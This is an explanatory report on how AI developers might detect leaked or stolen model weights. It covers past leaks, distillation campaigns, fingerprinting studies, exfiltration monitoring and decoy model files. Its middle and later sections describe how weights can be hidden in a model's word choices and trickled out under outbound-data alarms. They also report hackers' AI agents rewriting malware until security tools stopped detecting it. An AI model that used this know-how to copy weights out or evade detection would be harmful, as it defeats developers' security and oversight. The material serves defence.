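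A weights file is a long list of numbers. To answer a prompt, a program turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations. That sequence is often public, but finding good values for the weights takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. A copy of the file contains exactly the same values, so it works as well as the original on suitable hardware. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Rounding the weights to half a byte each, called quantisation, shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

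### NovelAI: an intruder in the code store

Anlatan sells NovelAI, an online service that writes stories and draws pictures. It launched its image generator, a customised version of the freely available model Stable Diffusion, on 3 October 2022. Three days later it announced on Twitter that someone had broken into its account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and that its source code had leaked.

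NovelAI's model leaked too. In a takedown notice of 30 November, published by GitHub (2022), Anlatan complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's page linked to the leaked software and included part of NovelAI's server code, which Anlatan could compare with its private original. Anlatan also listed 23 copies of the page made by other users, 16 of which had "NovelAI" in their names. People who share a leaked model have reason to name its source, as do people who sell stolen accounts.

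It is unclear whether Anlatan knew about the intrusion before the files appeared. Some reports date the leak to 8 October, two days after the announcement, but Anlatan had already described the code as leaked by then. It is also unclear what first alerted the company, so it may have detected the breach itself or heard about it from someone outside. The later copies are easier to classify because Anlatan wrote that it had "received information" about them, which suggests a tip from outside the company.

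### LLaMA and Miqu: files that left with permission

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. In early March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people without approval began downloading them. The files were easy to identify because they circulated under the model's name and any approved researcher could compare them with a legitimate copy. Within days Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, but it did not directly confirm that the files were genuine.

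Meta had no break-in to detect. An approved researcher's download looks the same whether the researcher keeps the files or passes them on, so Meta probably had little chance of discovering the leak before the link appeared.

The Mistral model also came from someone with legitimate access, but it appeared under a different name. The technology site VentureBeat reports that on about 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. The uploader did not say who had made the model, but told users to format their prompts as they would for Mistral's models.

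People started testing Miqu because it was surprisingly good. It beat every language model except GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on one test, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". The Hugging Face page *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* includes results from a user who labelled tests dated 29 January "Mistral_Medium", after a model whose weights Mistral had not released. The same user found that Miqu predicted text about as well as Llama 2, a model of the same size that Meta had released openly.

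On 31 January, three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

Mensch did not say whether Mistral had known about the leak before the upload. He said the copy was watermarked, meaning Mistral had built a hidden mark into it. If each customer had received a different mark, Mistral could have used it to identify the customer the copy came from, but Mensch did not explain how the company had traced the leak.

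Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch only commented on the upload that the poster "might consider attribution". Removal would have achieved little, because a developer cannot disable copied weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card, and users in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)* were already promising to upload the model again or share it by other means.

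### Two incidents in 2026 that involved code

Later breaches at AI companies are easy to mistake for leaks of weights. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered Mistral's internal code for sale at up to $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group had spread a tampered software package that stole developers' passwords and keys. Mistral confirmed that the intruders had got into a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software it supplies to developers. It said they had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

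The group claimed to have five gigabytes of code, including code for training and delivering models. According to the AI-generated summary in *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, the haul was 450 code repositories and included training data. Neither source mentions weights. Five gigabytes would hold at most 2.5 billion weights at two bytes each, or 10 billion at half a byte, so the haul could have included a small model but not one the size of Miqu.

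Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026 because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anthropic also accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. This is called *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another without taking its weights. A firm that distils a model has to send it many questions, which the developer can look for in its records. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on their own computers, so the developer has no record of their questions.

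### How an owner can recognise a copy

Anyone with a stolen model can put it behind a website and sell its answers, which leaves the owner with no files to compare. Even with the files, a simple comparison would fail if somebody had quantised the model or trained it further, because either step changes the weights.

The owner therefore needs a *model fingerprint*, a pattern in the model's behaviour that survives such changes. The owner chooses prompts to which the model gives distinctive answers. Ordinary questions don't work, since nearly every model will answer that Paris is the capital of France. The owner then sends the prompts to the suspect service and counts the matches. The owner also sends them to unrelated models to see how many matches to expect from a model that is not a copy.

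*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create distinctive answers artificially. Suppose the owner's model answers B to a question with options A to D. The owner picks an option to which the model assigns a very low probability, such as D, and uses a program to search for a string of text that, placed before the question, makes the model answer D. The search exploits quirks of that model's weights, so the string should also work on a copy but usually not on a model that somebody else trained.

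The method keeps a question only if the string changes the model's answer decisively. Let *q* be the probability that the model answers D, and let L = log(q / (1 − q)), which is positive when D is more likely than not. The question's margin is

Γ = min(L with the string, −L without it)

A large margin means D is unlikely without the string and likely with it. If Γ = 3, the probability of D is at most 5% without the string and at least 95% with it.

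Further training can weaken the string's effect. In the team's tests, L with the string was at most 2.97 lower in a modified copy than in the original for 90% of the combinations of copy and question. At Γ = 5, a copy within that limit would still answer D at least 88% of the time. An unrelated model within the corresponding limit, which also covered 90% of combinations, would answer D at most 27% of the time. A larger margin is not always better, because the strongest strings can start to push unrelated models towards D as well.

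### How quickly chance matches become unlikely

An unrelated model that picks one of four options at random has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the expected answer to one question. Its chance of matching every answer is about 1 in 1,000 for five questions (0.25^5) and about 1 in a million for ten.

A modified copy will miss some questions, so the owner cannot require a perfect score. The table gives the chance that an unrelated model reaches various scores on 20 questions, assuming its answers are independent. The last column applies if the strings push unrelated models towards the expected answer, so that they give it 40% of the time.

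| Matches out of 20 | Chance at a 25% match rate | Chance at a 40% match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 72 | 1 in 4 |
| 12 or more | 1 in 1,070 | 1 in 18 |
| 15 or more | 1 in 262,000 | 1 in 620 |

Fifteen matches are strong evidence in either case, but the evidence is more than 400 times stronger if the true rate is 25%. The owner should therefore measure how unrelated models respond instead of assuming that they guess.

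### What the tests found

Wu and colleagues used 20 questions for each of four openly available models with between 1.7 billion and about 8 billion weights. They compared these models with derived models 50 times and with unrelated models 37 times. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. This probability is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. The average was 0.986, and three of the four models had perfect scores, so the fourth must have scored about 0.944.

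The sample is too small to establish that false accusations are rare. Even if none of the 37 unrelated comparisons had looked like a copy, the true rate of false accusations could plausibly be as high as 8%.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which uses ordinary prompts and longer answers. The owner's model calculates how likely it would have been to write each piece of the suspect model's answer, and several public models do the same for comparison. If the pattern of probabilities fits the owner's model better than the others, the suspect is probably a copy. The method is meant for services that word their answers differently each time, because tests that look for an exact reply fail on them.

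The team tested the method on copies of six models, including copies they had quantised, trained further or merged with other models. At a threshold that would falsely flag 3% of unrelated models, the method recognised between 87% and 100% of the copies of five models, but only 54% of the copies of the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B.

Results also vary between studies. An earlier method called ZeroPrint averaged 0.91 in the tests by Wu and colleagues but scored between 0.69 and 0.83 in those by Yang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and different kinds of copies, so an owner could not assume that a method would reach its published accuracy with another model.

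Owners can get a more reliable signal if they prepare before the theft. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a signature into a model using 192 questions that each have two reasonable answers. The method edits the weights to reverse the model's usual answers to about half the questions and keeps its usual answers to the rest. A secret key determines which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1, and together the answers encode the signature with some redundancy.

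The redundancy lets the owner recover the signature from a damaged copy. The method sorts the answers into 24 groups of eight, and recovery works as long as 2e + r ≤ 16, where *e* is the number of groups with a wrong answer and *r* the number with an unreadable one. The owner can therefore recover the signature despite up to eight wrong groups, or up to sixteen unreadable ones. The team recovered it in every test on three models, including after further training, merging and quantisation. The models' average accuracy on standard tests fell by at most two percentage points.

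The owner also has to register the signature and key with a timestamping service before releasing the model. Otherwise a dishonest claimant could question someone else's model and then choose a key that makes its answers spell out the claimant's signature. The method doesn't help if the model leaked before its owner added a signature.

### The owner has to suspect someone first

All three papers assume that the owner already suspects a particular service and can send it questions. Wu and colleagues also assume that the service will answer the owner's prompts as it would any other user's, and that its operator does not know the secret questions in advance. The owner can therefore use a fingerprint to confirm a suspicion, but not to find copies or to test a stolen model that its holder never offers to the public.

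Card companies receive the fraudulent charges whether or not anyone suspects a particular shop, but a model's owner receives no record when a stranger uses a leaked copy. Fingerprints help attribute misuse to the leaked model (*a*), but they don't make the misuse more visible to the owner (*v*).

Testing every AI service on the market would be less reliable than testing only those already under suspicion. Suppose 5 of 1,000 services run a copy of the model, and the test detects 90% of copies but wrongly flags 3% of other services. It would flag four or five copies and about 30 innocent services, so only about 13% of flagged services would be running a copy. Repeating the test with new questions would remove some false alarms, but not those caused by models that really do behave alike.

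Copying is easier to suspect when the copy is public. In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew the model after outsiders used a fingerprint to show that it came from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) cite the case as a reason to develop such tests. They also found that an uncooperative host could defeat ten fingerprinting schemes, eight completely and two partly, while keeping the model useful to customers.

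Even a clear match doesn't prove theft, because the host may have a licence. Distillation can also make an independently built model behave like its source, and the two tests that require no built-in signature were designed to tell modified copies from unrelated models. If a distilled model scored highly, the owner would still have to find out whether anyone had taken the weights.

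## AI model weights used in private

A model fingerprint helps only if the owner can send questions to the suspected copy. If a state copied the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and ran it only on its own computers, the owner could not question it. This case is hypothetical. AI companies have published a good deal about people who misuse their models through ordinary accounts, but a developer would not see similar misuse of a copy run in private.

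The state would need little besides the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how developers can protect weights. It concluded that a thief with the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan by which a program combines the weights. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). At that price, 750 million words would cost less than $5,000. Today's largest models may cost more to run, but a state could afford many times as much.

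The hardware need not be large either. A model that takes up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) would fit in the memory of 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, although serving thousands of people at once would take far more chips.

### What each use would reveal

The table lists six things the state might do with the model, roughly from the most visible to the least.

| Use | Trace | Who could see it | Could they attribute it to stolen weights? |
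|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The files | Anyone | Yes, by comparing files or answers, but not who took them |
| Commercial service | The model's answers | Customers, and the owner if it can get an account | Partly, because distillation, a licence or ordinary access might also explain a match |
| Training a domestic model | A resemblance between the two models | Users of the domestic model, if the state releases it | Rarely, because distillation produces a similar resemblance |
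| Cyber operations | Break-ins and malicious programs | Victims and security firms | Very rarely, because attackers can use many other models |
| Intelligence analysis | Reports that stay inside the government | The state's own staff, or a foreign spy | Only with inside information |
| Internal AI research | Faster progress | Competitors, if the results come out | Hardly ever, because independent progress looks the same |

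The owner of a model can test a commercial service for the model's fingerprint, but a match may only mean that the service forwards requests to the owner's model. The published tests were not designed to rule this out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. A fingerprint test of the forwarded requests would presumably have matched Claude, although nobody had taken any weights. An owner can check for forwarding by sending the service an unusual question and looking for it in the owner's records.

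The owner of a domestic model can check its records for the many queries that distillation requires. If the owner initially thinks distillation is 20 times as likely as theft, and its records would reveal 80% of distillation campaigns, then finding no campaign still leaves distillation four times as likely as theft (20 × 0.2). An owner with incomplete records should therefore be slow to conclude that someone has stolen its weights.

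The evidence would be stronger if the domestic model resembled one that the owner had never released. AMSC's engineers had this kind of evidence when they found unreleased software in Sinovel's turbine. Anthropic says that all the distillation attacks it found between February and September 2026 targeted models that anyone could buy access to, and that it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. It would therefore be hard to explain a foreign model with Mythos's peculiarities by distillation, though someone with approved access could have passed on its answers.

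Victims of cyberattacks would see much the same attacks whichever model the hackers used, but a developer whose model weights were stolen would be unable to see how the hackers used them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected a Chinese state group misusing its models for espionage in September 2025. A year later, Anthropic described Russian hackers whom it linked to Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear, the group that broke into the DNC. Because these hackers used Claude, Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations in their plans and attacks. It also saw that when a security product detected one of their malicious programs, their AI agents rewrote the program until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic would have seen none of this if the hackers had run stolen weights on their own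 computers.

A sudden improvement in a state's hacking would not indicate that it had stolen model weights either. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI has given lone criminals abilities that used to require a skilled team.

One of the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Anthropic came from a user whom Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military. The user uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user thought Kimi was doing the analysis, and Anthropic learned of it only because Moonshot had sent the request to Anthropic's servers. A state with its own copy of the weights could do this kind of intelligence analysis without any outside company receiving the data.

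Internal AI research done with stolen weights would also be hidden. Anthropic reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used Claude to help with research on model architectures and to build environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Those requests left records at Anthropic. If a laboratory used stolen weights instead, outsiders might see only the results. A laboratory that saved a year of experiments this way would seem to be doing well, like the company in the earlier example that avoided failed chip layouts.

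### Distillation leaves records with the developer

A company that distils a model leaves evidence with the developer from the first day, though the developer may take a while to recognise it. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The companies reached the models directly, through cloud providers, and through "transfer stations", middlemen who resell access and hide where requests come from.

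The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommend that developers compare records with each other and with cloud companies, because the distillers spread their requests so that no single company sees the whole campaign. They further suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. None of these measures would affect a copy of the weights running somewhere else.

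Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as having no basis in fact or law. The agencies' account also has at least one error in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

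Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba show how detailed a developer's records can be. In a letter to two senators in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

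That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer might match. Since no single account would have stood out by its volume, Anthropic must have connected the accounts in some other way, as a bank connects cards. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Requests that share an instruction are easier to group.

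By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July, about 122 million more than its earlier count of 28.8 million. Some of the additional exchanges were probably older ones that Anthropic had missed in June. For all of them to be new, traffic would have had to average 2.2 million exchanges a day for the 56 days after 5 June, close to the peak of almost 3 million that Anthropic reported. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another group, so detection didn't end the campaign, but the continued requests gave Anthropic more to examine.

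Distillation can be harder to notice when a company buys other people's conversations with Claude instead of querying Claude itself. Some middlemen save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. The buyer never contacts Anthropic, whose records show only the middlemen's customers asking ordinary questions. Anthropic's servers still receive every question, whereas a thief who had the weights could run the model without sending Anthropic any.

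Stolen weights would also be worth more than a model made by distillation. In April 2026 the White House's science adviser wrote that foreign companies could not reproduce the full abilities of American models through distillation, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A copy of the weights has all the original's abilities. Distillation may still appeal to a company that only wants a cheap head start, since it needs no break-in and can begin with a few accounts. Anthropic's first announcement on the subject, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), described more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories through about 24,000 accounts.

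### Why the secret might still come out

A state programme would involve people, and any of them might talk. If *m* people know that the model is stolen and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × t)

If 200 people know that stolen weights are being used, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 18% after one year and 63% after five. With ten people, it is about 5% after five years.

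Few people might know that a model was stolen, because an analyst can use it without learning where it came from. In its section on biological research, Anthropic mentions the precedent of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned the programme's true purpose only when they were promoted. The precedent suggests that keeping staff uninformed limits how many people can reveal a secret, but that one senior defector can still reveal it.

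Hardware is a weaker clue because it could help reveal how much AI a state is running, but not whose model it is. Foreign analysts can often spot a large data centre from its construction, power supply or chip purchases, but they would see the same building if the state had trained the model itself. A small intelligence unit using a model to analyse documents would not need a large data centre.

A state that has stolen one of the world's best models may also want to use it more widely, for example by giving it to its ministries, its army or a favoured company. Unlike the password thieves whom Tripwire caught, the state does not need the income, but it still has to choose between keeping the theft secret and getting the most out of the model. The temptation to choose wider use is evidently strong, because Moonshot and DeepSeek both passed Claude's answers to their own customers even though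 Anthropic received every forwarded request.

Their customers, however, apparently noticed nothing. Two of them, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company and an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency, sent confidential logins to a model they did not know was Claude. Anthropic discovered the forwarding itself. If Moonshot had run stolen weights, its customers would have been just as unaware, and Anthropic would have had no forwarded requests to discover. Wider use would therefore raise the chance of exposure mainly by giving access to someone with a reason to test the model, such as a foreign researcher with an account.

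A stolen model also goes out of date. To keep up, the state would have to steal the next one too, and each theft gives the developer another chance to discover it. If each theft has a 20% chance of discovery, the developer has about a 67% chance of discovering at least one of five (1 − 0.8^5). This assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be if the thief kept the same hidden access throughout. The state could instead steal only one model and use it to improve its own.

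Foreign intelligence agencies could discover the theft no matter how the state used the model, as they apparently did with the DNC intrusion. They could also recruit someone in the programme. Such spying seems the most likely way for an outsider to learn that a state was using stolen weights only for analysis. But an agency would have to be watching the right people, and its warning might be as hard to check as the one the DNC received.

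A large programme probably could not keep such a secret for decades, but whether the developer learns of the theft in weeks or in years still matters a great deal. After five years, the state will have used the model for whatever it wanted and long since replaced it.

### Watching for weights on their way out

A developer that may never see its stolen model in use has to detect the copying instead. Model weights are much larger than passwords or Social Security numbers. RAND points out that frontier models take up terabytes and are expected to grow, which makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. A developer can set an alarm for unusual volumes of outgoing data and limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second.

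A limit on outgoing data works well on computers that have little reason to send any, but less well on the servers that answer customers, which often send hundreds of gigabytes a day. Suppose a data centre normally sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, give or take 50. A thief who adds 5 gigabytes a day will have a terabyte after 200 days, and each day's addition is only a tenth of the normal variation. Averaging over the 200 days would reduce the random variation only to about 3.5 gigabytes (50/√200), so an extra 5 would still not be conspicuous. Equifax's attackers also sent the stolen data out in small portions over encrypted connections.

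The thief can also shrink the file first. Quantising the weights from two bytes each to half a byte reduces a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which takes only 50 days to transfer at the same rate. An insider who can copy the file onto a portable drive does not need the network.

RAND therefore also discusses limiting who can read the weights. Most people and programs that use a model need only its answers, so the developer can keep the weights behind an interface designed to resist copying. Attempts to read the entire file would then be rare enough to investigate. RAND considers planning for the aftermath of a theft important but outside the scope of its study, which focuses on how developers can secure the weights.

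### Checking that answers match the model

A more sophisticated thief could hide the weights inside the model's normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of a server running the model. The attacker poses as a customer and receives answers whose wording carries hidden data.

The trick relies on how a model chooses words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program uses a random number to pick one. Suppose the candidates are "the" (60%), "a" (30%) and "one" (10%). The program picks "the" if the random number is below 0.6, "a" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "one" if it is higher. An attacker who controls the server can ignore the random number and choose "the" to send a 0 or "a" to send a 1. Both words fit the sentence,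 so a filter that looks for long strings of digits or improbable text would not flag the output.

But the program calculates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the customer's prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation. In the scheme proposed by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate, isolated computer does this for answers the server has sent. If the random number was 0.72, the word should have been "a", so "the" would be suspicious. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it because a model can process a finished text all at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput of writing it token by token.

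The two computers will sometimes disagree even without interference, because hardware rounds numbers in slightly different ways. If the random number is 0.6001, a tiny difference in the calculated probabilities can turn "a" into "the". The check has to tolerate such borderline cases, so an attacker can still hide data in them. In a test with one openly available model of 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which would slow a thief down at least 200 times. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

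The team divides thefts by speed. A very fast theft might use 10,000 servers at once, each sending out a ten-thousandth of the weights (100 megabytes for a one-terabyte model), and finish before anyone could intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives staff time to respond. If it takes many months, the model may no longer be worth having by the end. The thief must therefore go slowly or accept a high risk of detection. An alarm that comes too late to stop the theft is still useful to the developer, because nothing the thief does afterwards may ever reveal that the weights were stolen.

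The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻², or 1%, in its summary but as 10⁻² per cent in its list of contributions, so it is unclear how many false alarms to expect. The first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms in a million checks of honest output, and the second about 100. Some of these alarms would still be useful, because the check also catches software bugs. The team tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, which are much smaller than a frontier model.

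The method also covers only one route by which weights can leave. It does not help if a thief copies the weights from a backup or a development computer. It also does not help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the isolated computer would produce the same words and the check would detect nothing. Finally, it requires a second computer that holds the weights and that the attacker has not reached.

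One of the five researchers works at Anthropic, but the paper is a proposal, not a description of the company's own defences. Anthropic has explained in some detail how it recognises distillers and hackers who use its service, but that explanation does not apply to a thief who has the weights. Neither RAND's study nor the proposal is a developer's account of how it would learn of such a theft. Developers have a good reason to be vague in public, since a thief who knew how an alarm worked could try to avoid it.

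### Decoy model files

A developer can also leave false weights for an intruder to find. *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model file that sends an alert when someone loads it. According to NVIDIA, companies otherwise detected theft of AI models with the same tools they used for other sensitive data.

The decoy exploits a weakness in Pickle, a common format for storing models built with the programming language Python. A Pickle file can contain both numbers and instructions, and a computer carries out the instructions when it loads the file. Criminals can use this to spread malicious software. NVIDIA's team instead added an instruction to look up an internet address that exists only for that one file. The service that manages the address detects the lookup and alerts the owner. The model still works normally, so the person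 who loaded it may suspect nothing.

The developer then puts the file in a private folder where authorised staff have no reason to open it. The decoy needs no maintenance and, if well placed, causes few false alarms. The developer could also put the same instruction in a real model, so that it sends a report each time someone loads it.

NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats than Pickle, such as safetensors. A safetensors file holds the weights but no instructions for the computer to run, so it cannot raise this kind of alarm. A developer that uses only safer formats could still plant a Pickle file as a decoy, but an experienced intruder might find it suspicious.

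A decoy model loaded on a computer without an internet connection cannot send an alert, and the decoy documents that Canarytokens supplies have the same limit. A careful intelligence service would probably examine stolen files on an offline computer. Copying the decoy without loading it does not trigger an alert either, and a spy who already knows where the real weights are does not need to touch it. The decoy is most likely to catch an intruder who tries out the model while still inside the developer's network, or a curious employee who is not very careful.

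If all these alarms fail, the developer may still get a tip from an intelligence agency or a defector years later. If it had kept records of outgoing traffic, it could then check them, as Google checked Ding's uploads after 587 days. To check old answers for hidden data, it would also need the prompts, the answers and the seeds. It could not check the answers sent to customers who pay for services that promise not to keep their prompts and answers.
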